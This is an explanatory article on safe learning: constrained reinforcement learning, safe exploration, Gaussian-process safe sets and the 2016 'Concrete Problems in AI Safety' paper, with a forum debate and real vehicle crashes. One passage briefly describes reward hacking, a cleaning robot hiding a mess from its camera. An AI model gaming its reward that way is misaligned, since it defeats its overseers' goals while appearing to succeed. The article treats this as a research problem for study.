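# Safe learning: what "safe" means in constrained reinforcement learning, safe exploration, safe Bayesian optimisation and safe semi-supervised learning

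## Learning systems and four meanings of "safe"

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that must avoid some specified harm, either while they learn or afterwards. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that someone wrote in advance. Trial and error can cause harm. A robot arm trying out movements may hit the person beside it, and a program adjusting a medical device may try a setting that hurts the patient. Most research on the problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, with smaller literatures in optimisation and classification.

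Researchers in these fields use "safe" in four senses, and a system can be safe in one sense but not in the other three. Some call a system safe if the damage it does is low on average, while others require that it never make a dangerous move. Others require only that it can always return to where it was, or that it does no worse than whatever it replaces.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

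At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the *state* (for a drone, its position, speed and battery charge), chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π. A policy may involve chance, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function P that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a distribution for the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The score of a policy is its expected return:

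J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expectation, or average over all random outcomes. Two policies can have the same J even if one performs steadily and the other alternates between excellent and disastrous results.

The agent usually does not know P and R at first, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to act at random some fixed fraction of the time. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods ignore risk, and that a helicopter learning to hover this way may crash repeatedly.

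One could try to handle harm through the reward, by subtracting a penalty for every crash. But how large a penalty? If it is too small, the agent buys speed with crashes, and if it is too large, the drone never leaves the ground. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids the guess by giving harm its own signal, the *cost* C, and its own limit d:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C(π) is the same discounted sum as J(π), with costs in place of rewards. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. When the MDP is small and fully known, linear programming finds the best policy within the limits. Achiam and colleagues note that no comparably simple method exists for high-dimensional control, such as controlling a robot with many joints.

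Algorithms for solving CMDPs tend to reintroduce the penalty. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute part of the CMDP's popularity to reward and cost having the same mathematical form, which makes it possible to add them, with a weight λ on the cost, and optimise the total. The designer still has to choose the threshold d. This is easier to think about than the size of a penalty, but it can still be difficult, and García and Fernández list it among the main drawbacks of the approach.

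### Trying settings one at a time

In some problems the agent's actions do not change its state. An engineer tries a setting x on a machine, measures how well it worked, f(x), and can try any other setting next. This is called a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, with each setting an arm to pull. When the settings vary continuously and each trial is expensive, it is more often called black-box optimisation. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, state the safe version as maximising f(x) while one or more safety functions s(x) stay at or above a threshold h. (Costs have to stay below a limit and safety functions above one, but this difference is only a convention.) They also allow for a budget of failures, which may be fairly large if a failure is the crash of an expensive simulation but is zero if a failure is an injury.

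Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) observe in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that a bandit algorithm can play any arm at any time, whereas an agent in an MDP has to travel to the state it wants to examine. It may have to pass through unsafe states to get there, and may then find no safe way out.

Without assumptions, no one can tell whether an untried setting is safe, because the safety function may jump suddenly and a setting right next to a good one can be disastrous. Researchers therefore assume that similar settings give similar results, and they usually model this with a *Gaussian process*. From a few noisy measurements, it produces a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point x. On a graph, this is a curve with error bars that are narrow near the measurements and wide far from them. The error bars run from μ(x) −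 √β·σ(x) to μ(x) + √β·σ(x), where β sets how cautious to be.

A safe algorithm judges a setting by the unfavourable end of its interval. Suppose the threshold is 6 and the model predicts 8 for some setting, with error bars from 5 to 11. The setting is probably fine, but the algorithm avoids it because the error bars extend below 6. Acting on the worst case that the data still permit is called *pessimism*.

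Two assumptions about smoothness recur in the theory. A *Lipschitz constant* L caps how fast the function can change. If L is 2 and a tested point certainly has a value of at least 9, then any point at distance 1 has a value of at least 7. An *RKHS norm bound* caps the overall complexity of the function, relative to the notion of similarity that the designer built into the Gaussian process. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses problems of this sort, with examples including medical treatment, recommender systems and robot control. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, tries only settings in a *safe set*, which contains the settings it can certify as safe using its current model.

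### Labelled and unlabelled data

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example X-ray images into healthy and diseased, and takes no actions. It learns from *labelled* examples, each an image paired with the correct answer. Labels are expensive because a radiologist has to supply them, but *unlabelled* images are plentiful. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, in the hope that the shape of the unlabelled data shows where one category ends and the next begins.

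In semi-supervised learning, the extra unlabelled data sometimes mislead the algorithm. The resulting classifier may then make more mistakes than one trained on the few labelled examples alone, and this is the only harm at issue, because nobody is hurt during training.

### Average cost, every step, a way back, and a baseline

*Average-cost safety* is the CMDP condition J_C(π) ≤ d. It limits the expected cost, so individual runs may exceed d, and sufficiently rare runs may exceed it by a lot.

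*Stepwise safety* requires every action or setting tried during learning to satisfy the constraint. Wachi and colleagues write the strict form as c(s, a) ≤ ξ with probability 1 at every time step, where ξ is the limit on a single step. This requirement is easy to impose if someone can specify in advance what is dangerous. *Guardian* (2025), for instance, assumes an external test that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden, and allows only policies that give forbidden actions zero probability. Turchetta and colleagues study the harder case in which the agent must learn which states are dangerous without entering them.

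*Recoverability* means that from every state the agent enters, it can return to states it knows to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) introduced the idea in response to an assumption in most theories of exploration, called ergodicity, that any state is reachable from any other. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly again after a crash. The paper also gives the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift back up. Recoverability is different from safety at each step because every metre of the descent may be gentle, so checking each step separately would reveal no problem until the skier had reached the bottom.

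*Baseline safety* compares the result of learning with an existing policy or classifier. A new policy must earn at least as much reward as the old one, perhaps minus a small margin, and a new classifier must make no more errors than the old one. García and Fernández describe a version in which a reasonably good policy is already in place, and exploration may improve on it as long as expected return stays above a set minimum. This standard need not consider harm in the ordinary sense, so a new policy can be as reckless as the old one and still count as safe if it earns as much reward.

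One example distinguishes all of these. Suppose a drone makes 100 flights. Each flight is an *episode*, meaning one complete attempt from start to finish, and its cost is the number of times the drone hits a wall. The cost is 0 in ninety episodes and 5 in the other ten, and the limit is 1.

The mean cost is 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5, well under the limit, so the drone is safe on average cost. If the same limit applies to each episode, ten episodes break it. A designer might also choose an intermediate constraint that caps how often an episode may exceed the limit. The drone's record just satisfies "at least 90% of episodes within the limit" but fails at 95%. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists such probabilistic constraints alongside the average ones.

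A limit on each episode differs from a limit on each step. If the drone touches a wall once in each of five steps, each step costs 1, so the drone meets a stepwise limit of 1 but exceeds an episode limit of 1. Wachi and colleagues convert an episode limit into a stepwise one. They treat the episode's limit as a budget, subtract each cost as it occurs, and require that no step costs more than what remains. Because costs are never negative, keeping to the remaining budget at every step is equivalent to keeping to the total. In the drone's case, the first touch uses up the budget of 1 and the second breaks the limit. In a bandit problem the two kinds of limit are the same, because each trial is one step long.

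Whether the drone was recoverable depends on how the ten bad flights ended, which the costs do not show. The drone can recover from five scrapes followed by a normal landing, but not from five scrapes and a plunge into a lake. Baseline safety depends instead on how the drone's average reward compares with the old policy's. If the drone earned an average of 20 and the old policy earned 18, it passes. If the old policy earned 25, the drone fails, even if it had incurred no costs.

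The main reason to accept a limit on the average is that, as Wachi and colleagues note, constraints that must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward. An average limit is also sensible where a low total in one episode offsets a high total in another, as with energy use or wear on a part, but it is a poor rule where nine safe episodes cannot make up for one bad one.

### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

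Many theorems in this field hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number such as 0.05. For example, one guarantee might be that, with probability at least 0.95, no trial in the whole learning run violates the constraint. If the entire run were repeated many times, with fresh measurement noise each time, at most about one run in twenty would contain any violations.

This is much stronger than a 95% guarantee for each trial. If each trial were safe with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all 100 trials in a run would be safe with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Keeping each trial's failure probability to at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005 is enough to make the whole run safe with probability at least 0.95, because the chance that at least one trial fails is never more than the sum of the trials' failure probabilities.

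The phrase can be added to any of the four meanings. With average cost, it produces a sentence that is easy to misread: "with probability at least 0.95, the expected cost is below 1." The 0.95 refers to the chance that the training data did not mislead the algorithm, not to the share of flights that stay under the limit. A policy with the drone's pattern of costs could meet this guarantee and still have a bad flight one time in ten.

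All such statements also hold only if their assumptions do. The 5% covers bad luck with the noise. It does not cover the possibility that the true function is rougher than the assumed Lipschitz constant allows, and nothing in the theorem puts a number on that. (The letter itself is no guide. Achiam and colleagues use δ for the size of an update step, and for Moldovan and Abbeel it is the probability of getting back, so that a large δ is the good case.)

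### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

Most of the ideas now called "safe" are older than the label. Howard and Matheson studied risk-sensitive decision processes in 1972, and Heger studied worst cases in reinforcement learning in 1994. In 2015, García and Fernández found that the field had no established taxonomy and proposed one. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance and/or respect safety constraints, during learning and/or deployment. The two uses of "and/or" make this definition broad. Baseline safety qualifies because it ensures reasonable performance, and a method that crashes many helicopters during training qualifies if the policy it learns flies safely when deployed.

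They divide the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that keep the objective but change how the agent explores. To illustrate a changed objective, they reproduce Heger's example of two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. The second has a return of 310 + 2γ both on average and at worst. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first policy because its expected return is one point higher, whereas the worst-case criterion selects the second. However, when Gaskett tested a worst-case learner in a simulated world with a cliff in 2003, he judged that its extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

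Methods that change the exploration either use outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher who steps in when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, or guide the agent by some measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that this category overlaps with changing the objective, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. They classify constrained MDPs under changed objectives, even though the agent still maximises the same return, and put Moldovan and Abbeel's work in the same category, despite the word "exploration" in its title.

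It may be more useful for a user to ask when the safety has to hold. García and Fernández describe a method by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) in which the agent learns the probability of ending in an error state, such as a crash, and then avoids such states. To learn that probability, it has to visit error states repeatedly, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real helicopter. Wachi and colleagues therefore record separately whether an algorithm guarantees safety during training or only after converging on a final policy. Algorithms that limit cumulative cost usually aim for safety after convergence, while those with limits on each step typically aim for safety during training as well.

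The average over the drone's 100 flights can hide this. Suppose all ten bad flights were among the first twenty, while the policy was still changing. The mean cost is then 2.5 over those twenty flights, well above the limit of 1, and 0 over the remaining eighty. The finished policy looks safe even though the early ones were not, and the overall mean of 0.5 does not describe any policy the drone used.

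An agent that must stay safe while it learns also needs some knowledge to start with. García and Fernández argue that in a high-risk environment no agent can avoid every bad state without outside knowledge, because it would have to visit a state before it could mark it as bad. Turchetta and colleagues therefore give their agent a few states known to be safe, and call the task hopeless without a safe place to start. The alternative is to learn without acting, from records of an earlier system's behaviour. Training on such records exposes nobody to danger, but the resulting policy has never been tried.

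## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and what it asked of safe exploration

By 2016 safe exploration had its own surveys, but it played little part in the public debate about dangerous AI, which was mostly about hypothetical superintelligent machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, tried to connect the two. It proposed studying *accidents*, cases where a system built for one purpose produces harmful results that its designer did not expect. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been speculative and that the concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research.

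The paper lists five research problems, sorts them by where the design goes wrong, and suggests experiments for each, but it contains no theorems or experimental results. In two of the problems, the designer has written down the wrong objective. An office-cleaning robot may knock over a vase because its reward does not mention vases (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess so that its camera no longer sees it (reward hacking). In the third, scalable oversight, the designer can judge the robot's work correctly, but it is impractical to do so often. The other two arise even if the objective is right, because the robot has learned too little. It may do harm while experimenting (safe exploration), or it may meet a situation unlike its training (distributional shift).

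"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates unsafe exploration with a robot that tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper asks that exploration have no negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh its long-term value. This does not quite match any of the four meanings of "safe". "Irrecoverable" suggests recoverability, but "outweigh" permits harm whenever the information is worth more, and the paper doesn't quantify the harm or the value.

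### Why hard-coded rules run out

In an Atari game, a badly chosen experiment loses the agent some points at worst, but a real robot may destroy itself or get stuck permanently. Like García and Fernández, Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods don't account for this risk, whether they choose actions at random or treat anything untried as promising. More sophisticated exploration could be more dangerous, since an agent that follows one bad plan for many steps may end up in a worse situation than one that acts at random.

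Engineers can already program a helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" accepts that this approach works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. But an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in a great many ways, and designers are unlikely to write a rule against each one, so the agent has to predict danger for itself. "Concrete Problems" suggests that this should often be possible with little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge of tigers to see which is safer.

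The argument is strong against lists of dangerous actions but weaker against lists of dangerous outcomes. A grid operator can say that a blackout is bad, and how bad, without knowing which of thousands of switching sequences would cause one. Constrained reinforcement learning needs such a statement, expressed as a cost, and the algorithm then has to find actions that keep the cost down. If the designers have overlooked a type of harm, the cost does not include it and the algorithm will not avoid it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies such harm as a side effect, so a complete solution to safe exploration would not address it.

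### Six routes to safer exploration

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six general routes to safe exploration and refers readers to García and Fernández's survey and one other for the details. One route is to change what the agent maximises so that rare disasters count for more. The agent might optimise its worst case, keep the probability of a very bad result small, or be penalised for variance. The paper cites a 2014 algorithm by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor based on *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average over only the worst outcomes. The drone with ten bad flights in a hundred had an average cost of 0.5, but its average over the worst tenth of flights is 5. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks, though its authors expected some of them to carry over.

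Two other methods reduce real-world exploration. An agent that learns from expert demonstrations starts with near-optimal behaviour, and its designers can limit how far any further learning departs from what the expert did. An agent trained in a simulator can crash there safely, then follow a more cautious policy on the real machine. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expects that some real exploration will always be necessary, because simulators do not capture complex situations perfectly. It leaves open how to update a policy safely by combining somewhat inaccurate simulated data with accurate real data collected under other policies.

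*Bounded exploration* is the approach closest to the safe-learning literature. A quadcopter far above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another policy will have time to rescue it. If the agent has a model of its surroundings, it can also predict whether an action would take it out of the region known to be safe. The works cited here define safety differently. Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent can always get back, as do Turchetta and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), who tuned robot settings, measure performance and safety separately and keep the safety measure within its limit with high probability. "Concrete Problems" also credits Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) with limiting the probability of a hugely negative reward. This overstates their result, which is a high-confidence lower bound on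 a policy's average return, not on the return of single runs. "Concrete Problems" does not discuss which kind of safety a designer should prefer.

*Trusted policy oversight* limits exploration to actions from which an existing trusted policy could recover. For example, the agent may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull out in time. This resembles reachability analysis, a method from control theory that the paper mentions under distributional shift. In that method, a system optimises its performance on condition that a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region. Both trusted policy oversight and bounded exploration need reliable knowledge at the start, such as a safe region or a good model. For a power grid, that knowledge may be nearly as hard to provide as the list of failures it replaces.

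The last route is *human oversight*, in which the agent asks a person before it does anything risky. It may need to ask too often, or to act too quickly for anyone to judge. The agent would therefore have to recognise which of its experiments are dangerous, and find something harmless to do while it waits. The passages on simulators, trusted policies and human oversight, which make up half of the list, cite no earlier work.

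### The test environments

Amodei and colleagues also asked for a suite of toy environments in which careless agents cause catastrophes. The catastrophes should have enough pattern for a clever agent to predict and avoid them, but they should differ in kind and include abstract as well as physical ones. Helicopter competitions and Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated Mars rover already partly met this need, but an agent can overfit to the hazards of one environment. The eventual goal was a single architecture that could learn to avoid the catastrophes in every environment of the suite. This goal is demanding because an agent that satisfies one known constraint in one environment may be unable to recognise a new type of danger by its resemblance to others.

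*Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, mentioned that some of the problems were already making their way into OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI later released Safety Gym, a benchmark in which agents have to reach goal states and avoid unsafe ones.

### Where semi-supervised learning enters

Semi-supervised learning comes up in two places in the paper, both outside the section on safe exploration. Under scalable oversight, the authors propose *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes or steps but is scored on all of them. In the version that interests them most, the agent can ask to see particular rewards. A cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result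 well, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier and still useful. The simplest experiment they suggest is balancing a pole on a cart with the reward available in a random 10% of episodes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a baseline for such experiments that ignores the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the labelled ones. It predicts that this baseline will learn very slowly and sets the challenge of learning faster, ideally almost as fast as if every episode were labelled. Someone concerned with baseline safety would also want to know whether the unlabelled episodes can make the agent worse than the baseline, for instance by leading it to trust a bad proxy for the reward. The paper does not ask for any guarantee against this.

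The other place is the section on distributional shift, which warns about *generative* models. These describe how the inputs in each category are distributed, and one can fit them to labelled and unlabelled data together by maximising the probability of all the observed data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes a large body of evidence that this can perform very poorly when the model is wrong. Suppose a set of chest X-rays comes from two hospitals whose machines produce visibly different images, and the model assumes exactly two clusters. With ten labelled images and ten thousand unlabelled ones, the best fit may be one cluster for each hospital, in which case the classifier distinguishes the hospitals rather than healthy and sick patients.

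"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites five works for this warning, including Cozman and Cohen's *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) and Li and Zhou's *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* (2015). The second title nearly states the guarantee of never doing worse than supervised learning. "Concrete Problems" cites that work only as evidence that the harm occurs, and does not list such a guarantee among the things to pursue.

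### Whose mistakes count as accidents?

The term "safe exploration" later caused a dispute on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In the post *Exploring safe exploration*, the user evhub criticised the usual definition, which is that the agent should not make "an accidental mistake". If an accident is any failure the engineer did not intend, the definition covers most of AI safety. If it is only a failure the agent itself did not intend, the definition makes sense only for an agent with coherent goals, and helping such an agent avoid these failures just makes it more capable. If it is anything that earns a low reward, then every failure to generalise is an accident too.

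evhub preferred to define the problem by the type of exploration involved. A drone that looks down a corridor to find the exit is exploring *within* an episode, and its reward for that flight already encourages this. A drone that tries an odd manoeuvre so that later flights will go better is exploring *across* episodes. Designers have to add an incentive for this second behaviour, and it can conflict with doing well on the present flight. On evhub's account, safe exploration research is about reducing that conflict.

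Rohin, whose earlier comment had prompted the post, replied that he was only reporting how machine-learning researchers use the term, and that safety researchers should not give it a second meaning. He agreed that the definition does not suit powerful AI systems, because it depends on an engineer outside the whole system. He thought it made a lot of sense for present systems, since the engineer's knowledge can guide training, for example so that a self-driving car learns without a single collision. He also asked for a case that would count as improving exploration across episodes but not as preventing accidental mistakes. evhub could not give one, and said that "accidental mistake" might not be a meaningful concept.

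Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, expected the boundaries between episodes to matter less over time and disliked drawing a sharp line between accidents and everything else. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but designers also want to avoid motions that wear the arm out faster. Aray repeated a joke that agents currently learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. For now, helping agents learn from fewer trials therefore probably makes exploration safer too.

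Another participant suggested measuring *regret*, the reward that a learner loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. If catastrophes lose enough reward to dominate the total, a learner with low regret has to avoid them. This measure is close to the definition in *Concrete Problems*, which also weighs harm against the value of exploring. A learner would still need outside knowledge to avoid a catastrophe it has never seen.

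Most of this is a disagreement about a word, but one substantive point remains. An agent that has learned the wrong goal will explore in ways that serve that goal, and has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong. evhub wanted research on exploration that would expose such errors. Amodei and colleagues had defined safe exploration as a problem that remains when the objective is *correct*, so methods that answer their request do not address evhub's concern. Nor did evhub think this made the existing work useless. (evhub also regarded the constraints in constrained optimisation as mostly part of the objective, which would make choosing the cost a matter of saying what the designer wants.)

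### Two car crashes

Raji and Dobbe (2023) raised a different objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that compares three of the five problems with real failures. They use self-driving cars as their example for safe exploration because companies collect training data by driving on public roads. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the crash was fatal. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, failed to identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk and killed her.

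Each car had a person at the wheel who could have intervened. The Uber operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and Raji and Dobbe report that the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, the Board's findings included overreliance on automation, and it judged that Autopilot's steering-wheel monitoring did not keep the driver engaged.

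These crashes are only loosely examples of exploration. As far as the account shows, neither car was trying something unfamiliar in order to learn from it. Each followed its current policy and did not recognise what was in front of it, which is closer to distributional shift. The crashes are more relevant to human oversight. Amodei and colleagues worried that people would have too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, but these drivers had only one decision to make and were not ready for it. The crashes also raise a question of consent, since the people who shared the road with these cars bore part of the risk of collecting the data.

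Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment as their example of the scalable oversight problem. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles. Doctors revised their lung-cancer guidelines after a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, but only four of those patients had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe object more generally that judging a system by what its designer intended, as the 2016 taxonomy does, leaves out harms that a company knows about and accepts. They chose their cases to fit the categories, so the paper cannot show how common such failures are, and they call it an initial investigation.

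### Where surveys of the literature place safe exploration

Safety researchers later tended to file safe exploration under *robustness*, the study of systems that usually work but fail in some conditions. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, lists it there alongside verification and worst-case robustness. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used "safe exploration" as one of ten keywords for finding robustness research in a map of science made by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The map groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. The search also covered interpretability and the learning of reward functions from people.

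Forty-two clusters contained enough AI papers and enough keywords to qualify. After reading titles, Toner and Acharya kept 13, none of which was about safe exploration. The largest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that topic had drawn attention away from related problems. A simpler explanation is that papers on safe exploration may mostly cite other work on reinforcement learning and control, in which case they would be scattered among larger clusters on those subjects. Toner and Acharya give a similar warning about reward learning. The map also dates from before August 2021.

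*Concrete Problems* itself was in a different cluster on the map, made up of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. It was the second most cited work there, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and just ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Those are two of the best-known books on superintelligence, although *Concrete Problems* was meant to discuss accidents without invoking that subject.

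For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, finishing on 1 November 2023. They then followed citations from eleven influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*, and ended up with 383 papers. When they mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters, centred on controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. They also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. Noise and outliers were the most common type, and unsafe exploration was fifth, ahead of adversarial attacks.

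The two studies do not contradict each other, because papers can share vocabulary without sharing citations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which would pick up much of the research on safe reinforcement learning because its titles usually include "safe". Their review leaves out most preprints and all forum discussion, so it would not have counted the exchange on LessWrong. Most of the safe reinforcement learning studies they included tested their methods in simulation, and research that tested physical systems in the real world was relatively scarce. About a tenth of all the papers presented algorithms with proofs, often without experiments, while the algorithms that researchers tested often lacked comparable guarantees.

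## Exploring only where there is a way back (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012)

Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, which Amodei and colleagues cite for "bounded exploration", defines precisely what it means to have a way back. It starts from the problem that the best-known guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, so they don't hold where a mistake can be irreversible.

### Why optimists get stuck

The *R-max* agent of Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) starts by assuming that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, and plans accordingly. Its plan either earns nearly the best possible reward or takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it can correct its assumptions. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic guess with the frequencies it has observed. The number of guesses to correct is limited, and Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent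 comes close to the best average reward within a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Optimism does little harm as long as the agent can go back when an action turns out worse than expected. But an R-max agent values an untried step over the rim of a crater as highly as any other untried step. If it cannot climb out, it never learns about the rest of the map.

Brafman and Tennenholtz knew this. They describe a state with one good action, where any other action leads somewhere much worse, and say that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to choose correctly the first time. They consider their results interesting mainly when every state can be reached from every other. The theorem holds in other environments only because it measures a policy by the reward from its worst starting state. If an environment has a low-reward region that the agent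 cannot leave, the theorem guarantees only the reward an agent can get inside that region.

### A probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel do not require a certain return, since a run of bad luck can break almost any physical system. Instead, the user chooses a *safety level* δ. The agent leaves its home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time T, perhaps because fuel is low. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

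E_β[ probability of reaching s₀ from the state at time T ] ≥ δ

Here β is the agent's *belief*, a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. The expectation averages over this uncertainty, chance events and the recall time, so δ is only as reliable as the belief. An agent that underestimates the probability of steep slopes will overestimate its chance of getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel use small examples to show that simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state. It is also not enough to be certain that a way back exists. If the way back is equally likely to be up or left, and the agent cannot tell which, it may well choose wrongly.

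Planning with the average of the possible environments is also a mistake. Suppose a gate is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually. In the real environment, the agent has a 50% chance of staying locked in.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof converts 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a map. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one alternative in every clause true. On the map, each clause becomes a choice of three locations on the way home, and the agent can continue from a location only if the matching alternative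 is true. The agent doesn't know the values of the variables, and it has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

### The two-step approximation

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. It does use the average environment, but adds a correction for the uncertainty that averaging hides:

correction(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)) ], summed over next states s′

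P is the true transition probability, which the agent does not know, and p is the average of P under the agent's belief. The correction is zero where the agent knows how the environment works and negative elsewhere.

First, the agent looks for the best return policy. It plans in the average environment, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the correction added at each earlier step. This gives every state a value v(s) that is never higher than the true probability of getting home from that state under that policy.

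The agent then looks for the exploration policy that maximises total reward plus bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places. Under this policy, the average of v at the recall time, plus corrections for the outward journey, must be at least δ. This second problem is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again.

The gate example shows how cautious this is. Suppose the gate is permanently open with probability 0.8, so the true chance of getting home is 0.8. Each attempt to go through has a correction of −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32, and the expected number of attempts in the average environment is 1.25. This gives v = 1 − 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.6.

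### Grid worlds and Mars

In the first experiment, the agent explored a grid of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. It could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. An adapted R-max explorer got stuck in low ground. The safe explorer avoided moves with no known return path, and in one case made a move it had avoided earlier, after seeing more of the map.

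In another grid, the most rewarding area to explore lay beyond a move with an 80% chance of a way back. The agent avoided this move with δ = 1 but made it with a lower δ. As with the gate, it calculated the risk to be twice its actual size. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint also increased the share of squares the agent uncovered, because ordinary explorers often trapped themselves.

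The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could not leave some craters. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
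|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Safe exploration with δ = 1 was impossible here. The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover constrained to δ = 0.98 in the average environment, without the corrections, did just as badly.

The table shows that accepting more risk let the rover learn more. It covers only one stretch of terrain and doesn't report how often a rover at each risk level would get stranded. The algorithm treats the rover's current position as home each time it plans, so δ limits the risk of each plan separately. Over 15,000 steps, those risks could add up to much more than 1 − δ.

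### Inferring which states are safe

Turchetta and colleagues returned to the same part of Mars in 2016 with a guarantee for the whole run. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adapts SafeOpt's Gaussian-process safe set to an agent that has to travel. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, which must be at least h, and the agent can take noisy measurements of it where it goes. If l(s′) is the lower end of the error bars at a state s′ that the agent may already enter, it certifies another state s as safe when

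l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the states and L is the Lipschitz constant.

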